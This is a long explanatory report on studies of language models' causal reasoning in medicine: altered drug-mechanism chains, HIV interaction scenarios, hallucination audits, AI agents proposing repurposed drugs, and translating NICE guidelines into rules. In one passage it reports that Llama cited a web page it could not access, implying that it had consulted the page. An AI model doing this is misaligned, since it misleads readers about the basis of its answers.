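For inverted links, the strict key counts both "fully blocked" and "contra-indicated" as correct, so guessing would score 50%. From recall, GPT-4o scored 15% even when the inverted link started at the drug, and only 47% when "partially blocked" was also accepted. The only other option was "no effect", so GPT-4o apparently chose it about half the time, although the question stated that the drug now did the opposite of what it normally does. With the facts supplied, it scored 94%. The newer models scored 63 to 79% from recall on the same questions.

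The control questions come closest to measuring invented links. In these, the researchers changed an interaction between part of the mechanism and a randomly chosen protein with no role in it, so the correct answer was "no effect". When the change was the deletion of an interior link, the models answered wrongly from recall in 24 to 60% of cases. Their explanations often treated the random protein as part of the drug's mechanism. Mohan and Karaletsos did not count how many wrong answers contained this mistake, and a few of the random proteins may have real roles that the database omits. Still, the result suggests that leading questions are risky, because a model may build a protein that the researcher mentions into its explanation of how a drug works.

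Longer chains also seemed to produce more errors, as expected if each link adds a chance of failure. But when the researchers fitted a statistical model to 2,000 answers about deleted and inverted interior links, neither chain length nor the position of the altered link had a significant effect, though the disputed answer key may have hidden an effect.

### Explanations of HIV drug interactions

In *Consistency in causal reasoning for large language models*, Prosperi, Rancati and colleagues (2026) asked experts to judge the models' explanations. A database can supply the answers to thousands of questions, but not a doctor's judgment of whether an explanation is sound. The researchers had GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B write 60 short scenarios about HIV drugs, other medicines and side effects, 20 for each of Pearl's three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Each scenario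 came with a yes-or-no question, the model's answer and a brief explanation.

Six experts, three physicians and three with doctorates in pharmacy, rated the scenarios from 1 (nonsensical, or wrong medical reasoning) to 5 (highly sound and accurate). The mean was 3.42, a little above the rating that the scoring guide describes as naive or only partly satisfactory. The means were similar for association (3.55), intervention (3.34) and counterfactual (3.37) questions.

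Agreement among the experts fell more clearly, from 0.54 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for association questions to 0.46 for intervention and 0.33 for counterfactual questions, though the margins of error overlap. The rating also combines several judgements, so a mean of 3.42 can't be converted into a share of false mechanisms. For example, a scenario could lose points for being unrealistic even if its pharmacology was right.

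In one scenario, a patient on the HIV drug dolutegravir starts simvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering statin. GPT-4o answered that the risk of muscle pain would rise because dolutegravir can increase simvastatin levels. One expert called this claim "just wrong", writing that the two drugs do not interact according to treatment guidelines and other online resources. If the expert is right, GPT-4o invented the interaction. Its prediction of higher risk may still be correct, because statins can damage muscle on their own. In another comment, a panel member criticised the same explanation for not recommending a different statin but did not question the interaction.

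The reverse happened with the statin atorvastatin and another HIV drug, bictegravir, where a true statement about the mechanism led to a wrong answer. The question was whether adding atorvastatin would increase the risk of muscle disease in a patient with a history of it. The model that wrote the scenario answered "no" because the two drugs do not interact. The experts who commented on this pair agreed that they don't interact, but pointed out that atorvastatin raises the risk by itself. The model had instructions to concentrate on interactions, which probably contributed to the error. When the researchers put the question to models without those instructions, 47 of 50 answers were "yes".

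Llama's explanation of a case involving phenytoin, a drug that prevents seizures, fails for a different reason. A patient with a history of epilepsy had seizures after starting phenytoin while taking the HIV drug elvitegravir. Llama was asked whether the patient would have avoided them if the doctor had not prescribed phenytoin or had chosen another anti-seizure drug. It answered "yes", saying that elvitegravir can lower the level of phenytoin. Prosperi and colleagues report no expert verdict on that claim, so this evidence doesn't show that it was invented. But even if that is true, it only supports choosing a different drug. If the patient had seizures because of too little phenytoin, leaving it out would have given even less protection.

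Llama attached a web link to the US HIV treatment guidelines to this explanation, as it did to all the others it wrote. The link worked, but the model had no internet access. To test for this behavior, the researchers had listed several links in the prompt and asked the model to review them if it could. Llama had probably learned much of the guidelines' content in training. When asked directly, it correctly replied that it could not go online, but a reader who saw only the explanation would have assumed that it had consulted the page. GPT-4o cited no sources.

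### Repeating a question does not check the answer

Asking a model the same question again is not enough to check its answer. A model can give the same answer every time while another model, or the same model with fuller instructions, gives a different one. Prosperi and colleagues put the 60 questions to seven models, five times each, and measured agreement with kappa, a statistic on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In one configuration, Llama 3.3 70B's answers agreed almost perfectly across the repeats, with a kappa of 0.96. Their agreement with the answers that came with the scenarios was only 0.15, the lowest of any model. The experts had doubts about those original answers, so the low figure does not prove that Llama was wrong.

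Both models' answers were less consistent when the prompt included a relevant document, either an HIV guideline or a paper on drug interactions. GPT-4o's agreement with itself fell from 0.77 to 0.68, and Llama's fell from 0.96 to 0.78.

The yes-or-no format is another problem, because about 10% of the replies did not fit it and the researchers had to classify them by hand or ask again. In one of these replies, the model wrote that liver damage has many causes, so nobody could say definitively whether a patient would have avoided it without the antibiotic rifampin. That is arguably the best available answer to a counterfactual question about one patient, but it could not be scored as correct on a test that requires "yes" or "no".

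### Blood tests and causal diagrams

Several of the same researchers ran a similar study on blood tests, *Evaluation of Causal Reasoning for Large Language Models in Contextualized Clinical Scenarios* (Bhasuran, Prosperi and colleagues, 2025). They wrote 99 questions about eight common tests, including cholesterol and HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over recent months. A counterfactual question might be whether a smoker's HbA1c would be the same if she had never smoked. Four medically trained raters judged the answers from OpenAI's o1 and the much smaller Llama 3.2 8B.

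A majority of raters accepted 45 of the 66 association answers, 60 of the 66 intervention answers and 54 of the 66 counterfactual answers. According to the paper's abstract, the models were weakest on counterfactual questions, but by this count they did worse on association questions. The abstract also reports overall scores of 0.80 for o1 and 0.73 for Llama. The researchers calculated these by comparing each rater's verdicts with the majority verdict, so the scores partly reflect how much the raters agreed and are not the share of correct answers.

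Agreement was only 0.04 for counterfactual questions with the answer "altered outcome", partly because the models worded similar conclusions differently. When asked about the smoker's HbA1c, o1 answered "altered outcome" and Llama answered "decrease", but both explained that the value would probably have been lower.

The raters clearly preferred answers that traced a causal path, such as from quitting smoking to less inflammation to lower blood sugar. This preference is reasonable, but it can reward a persuasive story. On one question about quitting smoking, all four raters accepted o1's statement that smoking has no direct, immediate effect on LDL cholesterol. On a similar question, all four gave Llama top marks for explaining why LDL would fall. These explanations are hard to reconcile, and the raters had no external measurement to help them choose between them.

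Mathur, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs for Causal Reasoning in Medicine?*, tested six models on whole networks of causes, using data on complications in 3,856 first pregnancies and on brain injury in 71 children receiving life support. The models answered questions about every pair of variables, such as smoking and preterm birth, and also drew complete causal diagrams. The researchers compared the results with diagrams drawn by medical experts, counting missing, extra and reversed links, and how many conclusions about the effect of an intervention would differ. The second count matters because a single reversed link may change no conclusions or, near the start of a diagram, can change many.

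They found that the models did poorly when asked directly for causal answers and were much more useful for producing first drafts. Researchers could improve a draft by removing links that run backwards in time and checking the rest against patient data. The experts' diagrams contained only known causes, so, as with DrugMechDB, some of the models' extra links may be real.

### Missing facts or bad reasoning?

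Better sources should help if models fail because they lack facts, but may not if they reason badly from the facts they have. The drug-mechanism results suggest that missing facts are the problem, subject to the reservation about the answer key. When the prompt supplied the mechanism, o4-mini made errors on only 3% of wrong-sign added links, 7% of deleted links and 11% of inverted links, even in the interior of the chain.

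Other studies suggest that many errors come from faulty reasoning. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) tested 11 models on seven tasks. It defines a medical hallucination as any output that is factually wrong, illogical or unsupported by authoritative evidence in a way that could change a clinical decision. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro avoided hallucinations in 87.6% of its answers, and in more than 97% when prompted to reason step by step. Physicians who examined the remaining hallucinations attributed 64 to 72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or the order of events, rather than to gaps in knowledge.

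This is a share of the errors, not of all answers, so if a model errs in 3% of its answers, about 2% of its answers contain a causal or temporal error. The sorting of errors into types is also uncertain. In another part of the study, seven medically qualified annotators classified hallucinations in models' responses to 20 published case reports. Their average agreement on the type of error was 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. One annotator objected that a timeline left out the patient's earlier stomach surgery, while others objected to the timing of clinic visits.

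The trade publication HLTH (2026) described a test in which several models blamed a patient's cough on enalapril, a blood-pressure drug, although the cough had begun before the first dose. Dry cough is a well-known side effect of this type of drug, so the association is common in medical text. Gemini 2.5 Pro noted the correct order of events but still blamed the drug. The case is an anecdote, but it shows how a model can favor a familiar causal link over the facts about a particular patient.

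*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) found a similar pattern in British general practice. Of 178 failures in reviews of patients' medicines, 25 (14%) were factual, such as gaps in knowledge of a drug. The other 153 (86%) involved the patient's situation or how care works in practice. In 51 of these, overconfidence led the system to recommend acting too soon, and in 49 it failed to adapt a standard protocol to the patient. These categories are broader than causal reasoning, so the 86% and the 64 to 72% measure different things.

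The type of task probably explains much of the difference between the studies. Answering a question about an obscure protein depends on knowing what the protein does. A medication review usually involves common drugs, which the model knows well, so most of the remaining errors concern how that knowledge applies to the patient. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) pairs each of its questions about clinical trials with a second question that checks whether the model knows the relevant facts, to help separate gaps in knowledge from errors in applying it.

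*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) examined 59 confirmed hallucinations in answers about European heart guidelines. In 42%, the answer gave a wrong numerical threshold, and in 24% it changed the strength or logic of a recommendation. Only 10% attributed a claim to a source that did not make it. Most of the errors were therefore close to the correct guidance, and a reader may find them harder to notice than an invented drug effect.

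The same audit shows how the counting method affects the result. An automatic checker flagged 606 possible hallucinations, more than twice the 284 that the auditors confirmed. The auditors attributed another 235 to mistakes by the checker, and most of the rest involved differences between guidelines or between versions of a guideline.

### How often clinicians notice

*Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* also includes a survey from September to December 2024. According to the abstract, 91.8% of respondents had encountered medical hallucinations and 84.7% thought these could harm patients. The abstract calls the respondents clinicians, but only 23 of the 75 were physicians, and the largest group was medical researchers, with 29. An earlier version of the paper reported that 37 participants had encountered hallucinations, a much smaller share.

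Respondents mentioned literature reviews 38 times, more than any other task, and treatment recommendations 13 times. About 85% of those who described how they dealt with hallucinations said they checked other sources. The survey cannot measure how often models make errors, because respondents could report only the errors they noticed, and people who had encountered hallucinations may have been more likely to volunteer for a survey about them.

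### What newer models do better

Models have improved most clearly at following the signs of a chain when the facts are available. GPT-4o rejected 22% of the wrong-sign chains with an added interior link, while o4-mini, released the following year, rejected 97%. When the models relied on recall, accuracy across all of Mohan and Karaletsos's altered mechanisms was 60% for GPT-4o, 76% for o4-mini and 77% for Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-4B is small enough to run on a single ordinary computer, so the gain did not depend on size alone.

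Recall of deleted interior links did not improve in the same way. The newer o3 scored 15% and GPT-4o scored 21%, while both scored 85% under the lenient marking.

Models have also improved on broader tests of clinical reasoning. According to Technology Networks, scores in *Large language model performance and clinical reasoning tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) ranged from 64% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, to 78% for Grok 4 and GPT-5, both from 2025. Newer models generally did better, but the test covered diagnosing and managing patients, not drug mechanisms.

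In *DrugTargetWorld*, the closest comparison for models released in 2026, even the best agents missed about a third of the true causes. Discovering causes from anonymous data is harder than recalling how a known drug works, so a current model may do much better on established mechanisms than the 2025 figures suggest but still struggle with new ones. Mohan and Karaletsos have published their questions and test code, so anyone planning to rely on a model can run the same test on it first.

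## If the mechanism is right, will the treatment work?

Even when an agent gets every link in a causal chain right, the drug it proposes will often do nothing for patients or harm them. Drug companies regularly have the same problem. Every drug that enters human trials has already shown signs of working in cells, animals or some other model of the disease, as *Advancing drug discovery using the power of the human genome* points out. Yet 51% of phase II trials, which look for early evidence of benefit in patients, missed their main objective between 2005 and 2015. In *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024) estimate that about 10% of clinical programmes end in approval. About half of all drug failures come from lack of efficacy and a quarter from lack of safety, according to the 2026 review *Translating genome-wide association studies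 at multiple scales*.

### What a single chain leaves out

A mechanism describes one route from a drug to a disease, but the patient experiences the sum of all the routes. If the routes do not affect one another,

total effect = effect by route 1 + effect by route 2 + … + effect by route n.

Suppose a drug prevents two deaths per 100 patients by reducing inflammation but causes five by damaging the heart. Treating 100 patients then adds a net three deaths, even though the account of how the drug reduces inflammation is correct. Multiplying the signs of the links in one causal chain shows whether that chain raises or lowers deaths, but not whether the drug does so overall.

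Some of the other routes start at proteins the drug was not meant to affect. Torcetrapib blocks a protein that moves cholesterol between particles in the blood, and it raised HDL, the "good" cholesterol, by 72% in a trial of 15,067 people at high risk of heart disease. Barter and colleagues reported in 2007 that 93 people died on torcetrapib plus a statin, compared with 59 on the statin alone. The drug also raised blood pressure, apparently through an effect on hormones unrelated to its intended target.

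The body, or a tumour, can also compensate for a drug's effect. Vemurafenib blocks a mutated form of the protein BRAF that drives some cancers. It shrank tumours in about half of melanoma patients with the mutation, but Kopetz and colleagues (2015) saw a response in only one of 21 patients with BRAF-mutated colorectal cancer. Prahalad and colleagues (2012) had already found a likely reason. When the drug blocks BRAF in colorectal cancer cells, the cells activate another growth protein, EGFR, and keep dividing.

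A treatment can also fail because the dose is too low, even if the mechanism is right. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the antiparasitic drug ivermectin stopped the coronavirus from multiplying in a laboratory dish. Schmith, Zhou and Lohmer (2020) calculated that the concentration needed to halve the virus's growth was more than 35 times the highest level that the approved dose produces in the blood.

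### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In the 1980s, doctors seemed to have a good reason to give heart attack survivors drugs against irregular heartbeats. Survivors who often had extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed those beats. Doctors were using the extra beats as a surrogate outcome, a measurement that stands in for what matters to patients, in this case survival.

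The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether suppressing the beats saved lives. Its design favoured the drugs, because the investigators first tried them on each patient and randomised only those whose extra beats they suppressed. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) reported the deaths over an average of ten months:

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
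|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs suppressed the extra beats, as doctors expected, but more than doubled the death rate. The extra beats may have been a sign of damaged heart muscle rather than a cause of death. Or suppressing them may have saved some lives while the drugs caused more deaths in another way. We cannot tell from the trial which explanation is right. Both drugs slow the electrical signal through the heart, which in damaged muscle can let the signal circle back and set off a fatal rhythm. That would fit the large excess of deaths from irregular heartbeats.

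Individual doctors could hardly have noticed the harm. A doctor with 20 such patients would expect one or two deaths in ten months with the drugs and about one without them, and would probably blame any death on the heart attack. The investigators continued the trial with a third drug, moricizine. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of the 665 patients taking it died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with three of the 660 not taking it.

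### Two COVID-19 drugs with plausible mechanisms

In early 2020, researchers proposed hydroxychloroquine and baricitinib for COVID-19 on mechanistic grounds. Neither proposal came from a language model. The British RECOVERY trial later compared each drug with usual care in hospital patients.

Hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, reduces the acidity of the compartments in which cells take up particles. The coronavirus needs that acidity to infect some types of cell, and the drug blocked infection in monkey kidney cells. Hoffmann and colleagues (2020) then found that chloroquine, a close relative, did not protect a line of human lung cells, the type of cell that mattered most. These cells carry an enzyme that lets the virus enter without relying on acidity.

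In the RECOVERY trial, 421 of 1,561 patients on hydroxychloroquine died within 28 days (27.0%), against 790 of 3,155 on usual care (25.0%). The death rate was 1.09 times as high with the drug (95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.23). This makes a reduction in deaths of more than about 3% unlikely, though it doesn't prove that hydroxychloroquine increased deaths.

Baricitinib is a rheumatoid arthritis drug that dampens the immune response. Richardson, Griffin and colleagues (2020) found it using the company BenevolentAI's knowledge graph, many of whose connections had been extracted from scientific papers by machine learning. They searched it for drugs that block AAK1, an enzyme that helps viruses enter cells. The graph held 378 such compounds, of which 47 were approved medicines and six bound the enzyme strongly. They chose baricitinib from these and suggested it might reduce both viral entry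 and inflammation.

In RECOVERY, 514 of 4,148 patients on baricitinib died within 28 days (12.4%), compared with 546 of 4,008 on usual care (13.6%). That is roughly one death prevented for every 80 patients treated. The age-adjusted rate ratio was 0.87 (confidence interval 0.77 to 0.99). About 95% of the patients were already taking a steroid, which also reduces deaths. When the investigators pooled nine trials of baricitinib and similar drugs, deaths fell by about a fifth. The two RECOVERY comparisons took place at different stages of the pandemic, so their death rates are not comparable with each other.

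The trial tested the drug and not the reason for choosing it. Dexamethasone and tocilizumab, which act on the immune system and were not chosen to block viral entry, also reduced deaths in RECOVERY. Baricitinib's effect on inflammation therefore probably explains most of its benefit, and its effect on AAK1, which led the researchers to it, may have contributed little. One success and one failure can't show that searching a graph works better than other ways of choosing drugs. Before the trials, a reader of the two proposals could not have reliably told which drug would save lives.

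### How agents' proposals did in the laboratory

Researchers have tested proposals from several language-model systems. Coated-LLM uses copies of GPT-4 as researcher, reviewers and moderator to predict whether pairs of drugs will work against Alzheimer's disease. Google's Co-Scientist generates hypotheses and ranks them through debate among agents. Robin, from the non-profit FutureHouse, proposes drugs and experiments, then analyses the data people collect in the laboratory.

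| System and models | What researchers tested | Test system | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coated-LLM (GPT-4) | 156 predictions about drug pairs | Published results, mostly from animals, plus assumed failures | 115 correct |
| Coated-LLM (GPT-4) | 11 predictions about drug pairs | Unpublished results from cells | 9 correct |
| Co-Scientist (Gemini 2.0) | Five drugs against three targets in liver fibrosis | Clusters of human liver cells | Four drugs worked, against two targets |
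| Robin (o4-mini and Claude 3.7) | Five candidates, then ten more, for macular degeneration | Human retinal cells | Y-27632 worked, then ripasudil |

The Coated-LLM scores are weaker evidence than they seem. In *Simulate Scientific Reasoning with Multiple Large Language Models*, Xu, Liu and colleagues collected 250 published drug pairs that had worked and only 30 that had not, because researchers rarely publish failures. To balance the data, they added 250 pairs without known results and assumed that these would fail. GPT-4 could therefore have scored well partly by recognising pairs that researchers had thought worth testing, and its training data may have included some of the published results.

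The 11 unpublished results avoid both problems, but nine of the 11 drug pairs had not worked, so a program that always answered "no" would also have got nine right, or 82%. Xu and colleagues regard the imbalance as realistic because most drug pairs fail. That is a fair reason to include many failures, but the imbalance makes accuracy a poor measure of success.

*Multi Agent Large Language Models for Biomedical Hypothesis Generation* (Xu, Soto and Shahnawaz, 2025) reports a later experiment on a new proposal. One predicted pair reduced the in vitro clumping of amyloid, the protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. The abstract reports this one success but not the number of pairs tested.

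The liver experiment is more informative because it included a comparison with a human expert. In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) asked Co-Scientist how changes in the packaging and marking of DNA might contribute to fibrosis, or scarring. The system suggested blocking three kinds of protein. Drugs against two, HDACs and BRD4, prevented scarring at doses that did not poison the cells. The drug against the third, DNMT1, was toxic and did not reduce scarring. Gary Peltz, the Stanford scientist who led the work, picked two other targets from the literature, and drugs against both failed.

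That result favours Co-Scientist, but it rests on only five targets. If exactly two of the five were good, three picks made at random would include both 30% of the time. People also helped make Co-Scientist's choices. Peltz's team had already narrowed the question to one area of biology, and experts selected the three top-ranked hypotheses, as *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* describes.

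Robin looked for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, in two rounds. After reviewing the literature, it proposed helping a layer of cells behind the retina to swallow debris. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Robin*, tested its five top-ranked candidates and found that the compound Y-27632 made the cells swallow more. (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025), in FutureHouse's own announcement, *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, put the number at ten.) Robin then used the results to propose more candidates. The researchers tested ten of these, and the best was ripasudil, an eye drug approved in Japan for glaucoma, which blocks the same enzyme, ROCK, as Y-27632.

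The size of ripasudil's effect depended on who analysed the data. Robin's analysis agent found a 7.5-fold increase in swallowing, while a human analysis found a 1.75-fold increase. Analysts have to choose which cells and signals to count, and those choices can change the result. *Put the Lab in the Loop*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, later gave the agent's figure as 1.89-fold, much closer to the human one. Both analyses showed an effect, but anyone relying on the agent's first figure would have overestimated it about fourfold.

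A single language model, without a team of agents, has had comparable success. In *Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models*, GPT-4 proposed pairs of approved non-cancer drugs that might together attack breast cancer cells. The researchers tested 12 pairs, and three scored above the positive controls, which were pairs included as a benchmark. After GPT-4 had seen the results, three of four new pairs had positive scores. The abstract reports only that these later scores were positive, not that they were above the controls, so the rise from 25% to 75% may overstate the improvement.

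*Nature* published the Co-Scientist and Robin papers on 19 May 2026. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), both teams say that their candidates still need further preclinical work and clinical trials. None of these laboratory results shows that a proposed treatment helps patients. Meanwhile, Google DeepMind (2026) announced that it would open Co-Scientist to individual researchers through an experimental tool called Hypothesis Generation.

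### What the experiments measured

Each laboratory result is itself a surrogate outcome, and some are further removed from patient benefit than others. Robin had suggested testing whether retinal cells swallowed fragments of light-sensing cells, as they do in the eye. Ghareeb and colleagues used fluorescent beads instead because these were available, and measured swallowing after three hours. The experiment did not test whether the drug would make the cells clear real debris, keep them doing so for years and thereby slow the loss of sight, all of which would be needed to help a patient.

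In Robin's follow-up experiment, cells treated with Y-27632 showed a threefold increase in the activity of *ABCA1*, a gene that helps cells get rid of fats. The researchers describe the gene as a possible new drug target, but they also say that more work is needed to find out whether such changes are specific to the drug or follow from any large increase in swallowing. If the gene becomes more active because the cells are swallowing more, a drug aimed at it might not help them clear debris.

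In the liver experiment, Guan and colleagues added each drug at the same time as the substance that causes scarring, so the result shows that the drugs can prevent scarring in these clusters of cells. Most patients already have scars when they are diagnosed, and a drug that prevents scarring may not reverse it. The most widely quoted figure is that vorinostat, a cancer drug that blocks HDACs, reduced one set of changes in the packaging of DNA by 91%. Google DeepMind's *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026) describes this as blocking 91% of "a damage response that can drive liver scarring", which a reader could easily mistake for a 91% reduction in scarring.

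Co-Scientist also proposed drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and some of them acted against leukaemia cell lines. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) uses this case to show how to word such a claim. The evidence supports saying that the system generated candidates, experts helped to choose among them, and selected ones worked in particular cell lines under particular conditions, but not that the system discovered new leukaemia treatments.

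One study used patients' records rather than cells. *AI-enabled drug repurposing in Alzheimer's disease* describes how Yan and colleagues repeatedly asked GPT-4 for promising existing drugs, then looked up its top ten in two large American databases. People taking metformin, a diabetes drug, developed Alzheimer's disease at 0.67 times the rate of the comparison group. The figure was 0.76 for losartan, a blood-pressure drug, and 0.84 for simvastatin. These results come from people and concern Alzheimer's itself, but they are associations in ordinary records, not trial results.

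### Were the proposals new?

If the literature already supports a drug, a good result shows that the agent can find and rank evidence. It shows less about whether the agent can work out a mechanism that nobody has described. The models that Mohan and Karaletsos tested did worst at that task.

In an article reposted as Kowatek's *Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists 'superpowers'?*, Steven O'Reilly of the biotech company Alcyomics said of the liver drugs, "There is nothing new here." He said researchers had already established that all the drugs act against fibrosis. Peltz defended the system by saying that two of its three picks worked while neither of his own did, although his had more evidence behind them. According to Google DeepMind, only a handful of papers had linked one of the successful drugs to liver fibrosis. Peltz told PsyPost, in *Google's AI co-scientist just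 solved a biological mystery*, that the output surprised him because he was writing a grant application on the same subject.

These positions are compatible, because O'Reilly is talking about whether the idea existed and Peltz about whether an expert would have picked it out. The experiment supports Peltz on that narrower point, though it covered only five targets. Google gave Peltz a small amount of funding for the tests, and several of its employees co-wrote the paper.

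Ghareeb and colleagues make a more specific claim for Robin. They accept that others had suggested ROCK inhibitors for wet macular degeneration, in which abnormal blood vessels grow under the retina, but say that nobody had proposed ripasudil for the dry form. Robin's search had found a paper in which the ROCK inhibitor Y-27632 helped human retinal cells swallow debris, so the main causal link had already been published. An earlier laboratory study, *Ripasudil alleviated the inflammation of RPE cells by targeting the miR-136-5p/ROCK/NLRP3 pathway*, had tested ripasudil on the same type of cell and discussed macular degeneration, but it studied inflammation, not the clearing of debris.

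Ali Ghareeb, an ophthalmologist on the Robin team, told The Scientist, in *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, that the wet and dry forms share early changes but have different genetic risk factors and diverge as they progress. These differences make it less obvious to apply a drug idea from one form to the other, but they are also a reason to doubt that it will work. The team's wording has become more cautious since the 2025 preprint, which announced "a novel treatment". *A multi-agent system for automating scientific discovery* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes "promising therapeutic candidates". The published version also adds KL001, an experimental compound that acts on the cells' daily rhythm. Rodriques and colleagues say that nobody has used it in humans and that, to their knowledge, nobody had proposed this mechanism before. KL001 is therefore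 the better example of a new idea, but it is much further than ripasudil from becoming a medicine.

Yan and colleagues observed that the drugs GPT-4 suggested most often for Alzheimer's disease were those that papers often mention alongside the disease. How often a model repeats a suggestion can therefore reflect how much people have written about the drug rather than how likely it is to work.

### Do causal claims need both trials and mechanisms?

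Evidence-based medicine, the movement behind most modern treatment guidelines, ranks trials well above mechanisms. Its founders argued in 1992 that a rationale drawn from the biology of a disease is not sufficient grounds for a clinical decision. The Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine's 2011 scale puts "mechanism-based reasoning" on the lowest of five levels. A randomised trial measures the combined effect of all the routes from a drug to an outcome, including routes nobody has thought of, while a mechanism covers only those somebody has described. Trials can therefore rank higher even if most proposed mechanisms are true.

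The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson challenged this view in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007). They hold that establishing a causal claim in medicine normally takes evidence both that the supposed cause makes a difference to the effect and that a mechanism connects them. Each kind of evidence makes up for a weakness in the other. Chance or bias can produce a difference where there is no cause, and a real mechanism may make no overall difference because another mechanism cancels its effect.

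A deliberately absurd trial illustrates their point. Leibovici (2001) took the records of 3,393 patients with bloodstream infections, divided them at random, and had someone pray for one group four to ten years after the patients had been in hospital. The group that received prayers had had significantly shorter fevers and hospital stays. Most people put this result down to chance because they know of no way for a prayer to affect the past. They are using knowledge of mechanisms to judge a randomised trial.

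Critics reply that patients can die when doctors demand a mechanism before adopting a treatment. In 1847, the physician Ignaz Semmelweis had doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and the death rate among mothers fell from about 18% in April to about 2% in June. Many colleagues rejected the practice, partly because Semmelweis could not explain the effect in terms they accepted. Russo and Williamson's supporters can cite the case as evidence that doctors do expect a mechanism before they accept a causal claim, but the critics think it shows why doctors should not require one.

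How much the thesis requires depends on how detailed the mechanism has to be. Phyllis Illari (2011) distinguished evidence that some mechanism exists from knowledge of its parts. If evidence that a mechanism exists is enough, a large, well-run trial can itself be that evidence, and Semmelweis's figures would have largely met the requirement. But the thesis then requires little that a good trial does not already provide. Its defenders answer that doctors still need mechanisms to decide whether a result applies to patients unlike those in the trial.

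The BRAF drugs support that answer. Their success in melanoma did not carry over to colorectal cancer. Researchers discovered that EGFR compensates for the blocked protein, which explained the failure and suggested blocking both proteins at once. They still needed a trial to find out whether this would work. Kopetz and colleagues (2019) tested such a combination in colorectal cancer, and median survival was 8.4 months, against 5.4 months with standard treatment.

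Neither camp gives much support for acting on an agent's causal chain alone. Russo and Williamson ask for evidence of a mechanism, which an untested chain does not supply, and they normally also want evidence that the treatment makes a difference to patients. The two camps disagree more about what to do with a surprising trial result, or how far to generalize a good one.

### Genetic evidence and success in trials

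When mechanistic evidence comes from a test in humans, it helps predict which drugs will succeed. A drug's target has genetic support if people who inherit variants that change the target's activity get the disease more or less often than other people. Mendelian randomisation is based on this idea.

Minikel, Painter and colleagues estimate that drug mechanisms with genetic support are 2.6 times as likely to succeed as those without it. The advantage grows with confidence about which gene is responsible. In *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, King, Davis and Degner (2019) found that genetic evidence more than doubled the approval rate where the causal gene was clear.

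Most drugs with genetic support still fail. If a quarter of programmes have such support and 10% of all programmes end in approval, a ratio of 2.6 means a success rate of about 19% with support and 7% without it.

The estimates are also mostly retrospective. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* points out that the early analyses did not select programmes that had started because of genetic evidence, so the gain from choosing future targets this way is uncertain. King and colleagues did find that the association held prospectively for diseases caused by a single gene.

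Genetic evidence can also warn of harm. *Human genetic evidence enriched for side effects of approved drugs* (Minikel, Nelson and Petukhova, 2025) compared the listed side effects of approved drugs with the traits that genetic studies had linked to each drug's target. A drug was twice as likely to have a side effect when its target was genetically linked to a similar trait, and the association was stronger for severe side effects. An agent that searches genetic data only for the disease being treated would miss these warnings.

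## What makes a clinical rule written by a language model unvalidated?

A clinical rule is unvalidated if nobody has tested it on the kind of patients doctors will apply it to. This is true even if the rule is clearly written, cites its sources and is based on a real mechanism.

A rule has fidelity if it matches its source, such as a guideline, and validity if it predicts correctly, or improves outcomes, in the patients to whom doctors apply it. A reader can check fidelity by comparing the rule with its source, but establishing validity requires patient data. If a guideline recommends a scan for people over 60 who are losing weight, a program that recommends the scan from age 50 lacks fidelity. A program that copies the guideline exactly may still lack validity in a country where infections cause most weight loss at that age.

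Language models produce clinical rules in three main ways. They translate a guideline into code, propose rules that a program then tests on patient records, or infer a rule from a mechanism without any data. The evidence behind a guideline can support a translated rule, and test results can support a proposed one, but a rule inferred from a mechanism has neither kind of support.

### Translating guidelines into logic

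Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to translate cancer guidelines into rules that a computer can run. The guidelines come from NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance for England and Wales. The model first lists the medical terms in the text, such as symptoms and scans. It then defines relations, such as "have" for a symptom and "offer" for a scan. Finally, it writes each recommendation as a rule, which in simplified form looks like this:

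offer(pancreatic CT) if have(pancreatic abnormalities) and not have(jaundice)

People can read and correct the output of each step before the next one begins. The prompts contained six worked examples, all from the pancreatic cancer guideline. To apply the rules to a patient, the model lists the facts in a description of the case, and a conventional program works out which rules apply.

Three clinicians compared the rules with the original recommendations. The model wrote 40 rules from the pancreatic guideline, and only one contained an invented detail. The guideline called for a CT scan, but the model wrote "pancreatic protocol CT", a more specific scan that nearby passages mention often. The model did worse on the lung cancer guideline, where the clinicians judged 54.8% of the translations correct. When it wrote the rules in a single step, using the same examples, 58.2% were correct, but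 that difference is well within the range of chance. Gupta and colleagues think the lung cancer guideline was harder because its recommendations vary more in structure, which made the pancreatic examples less helpful.

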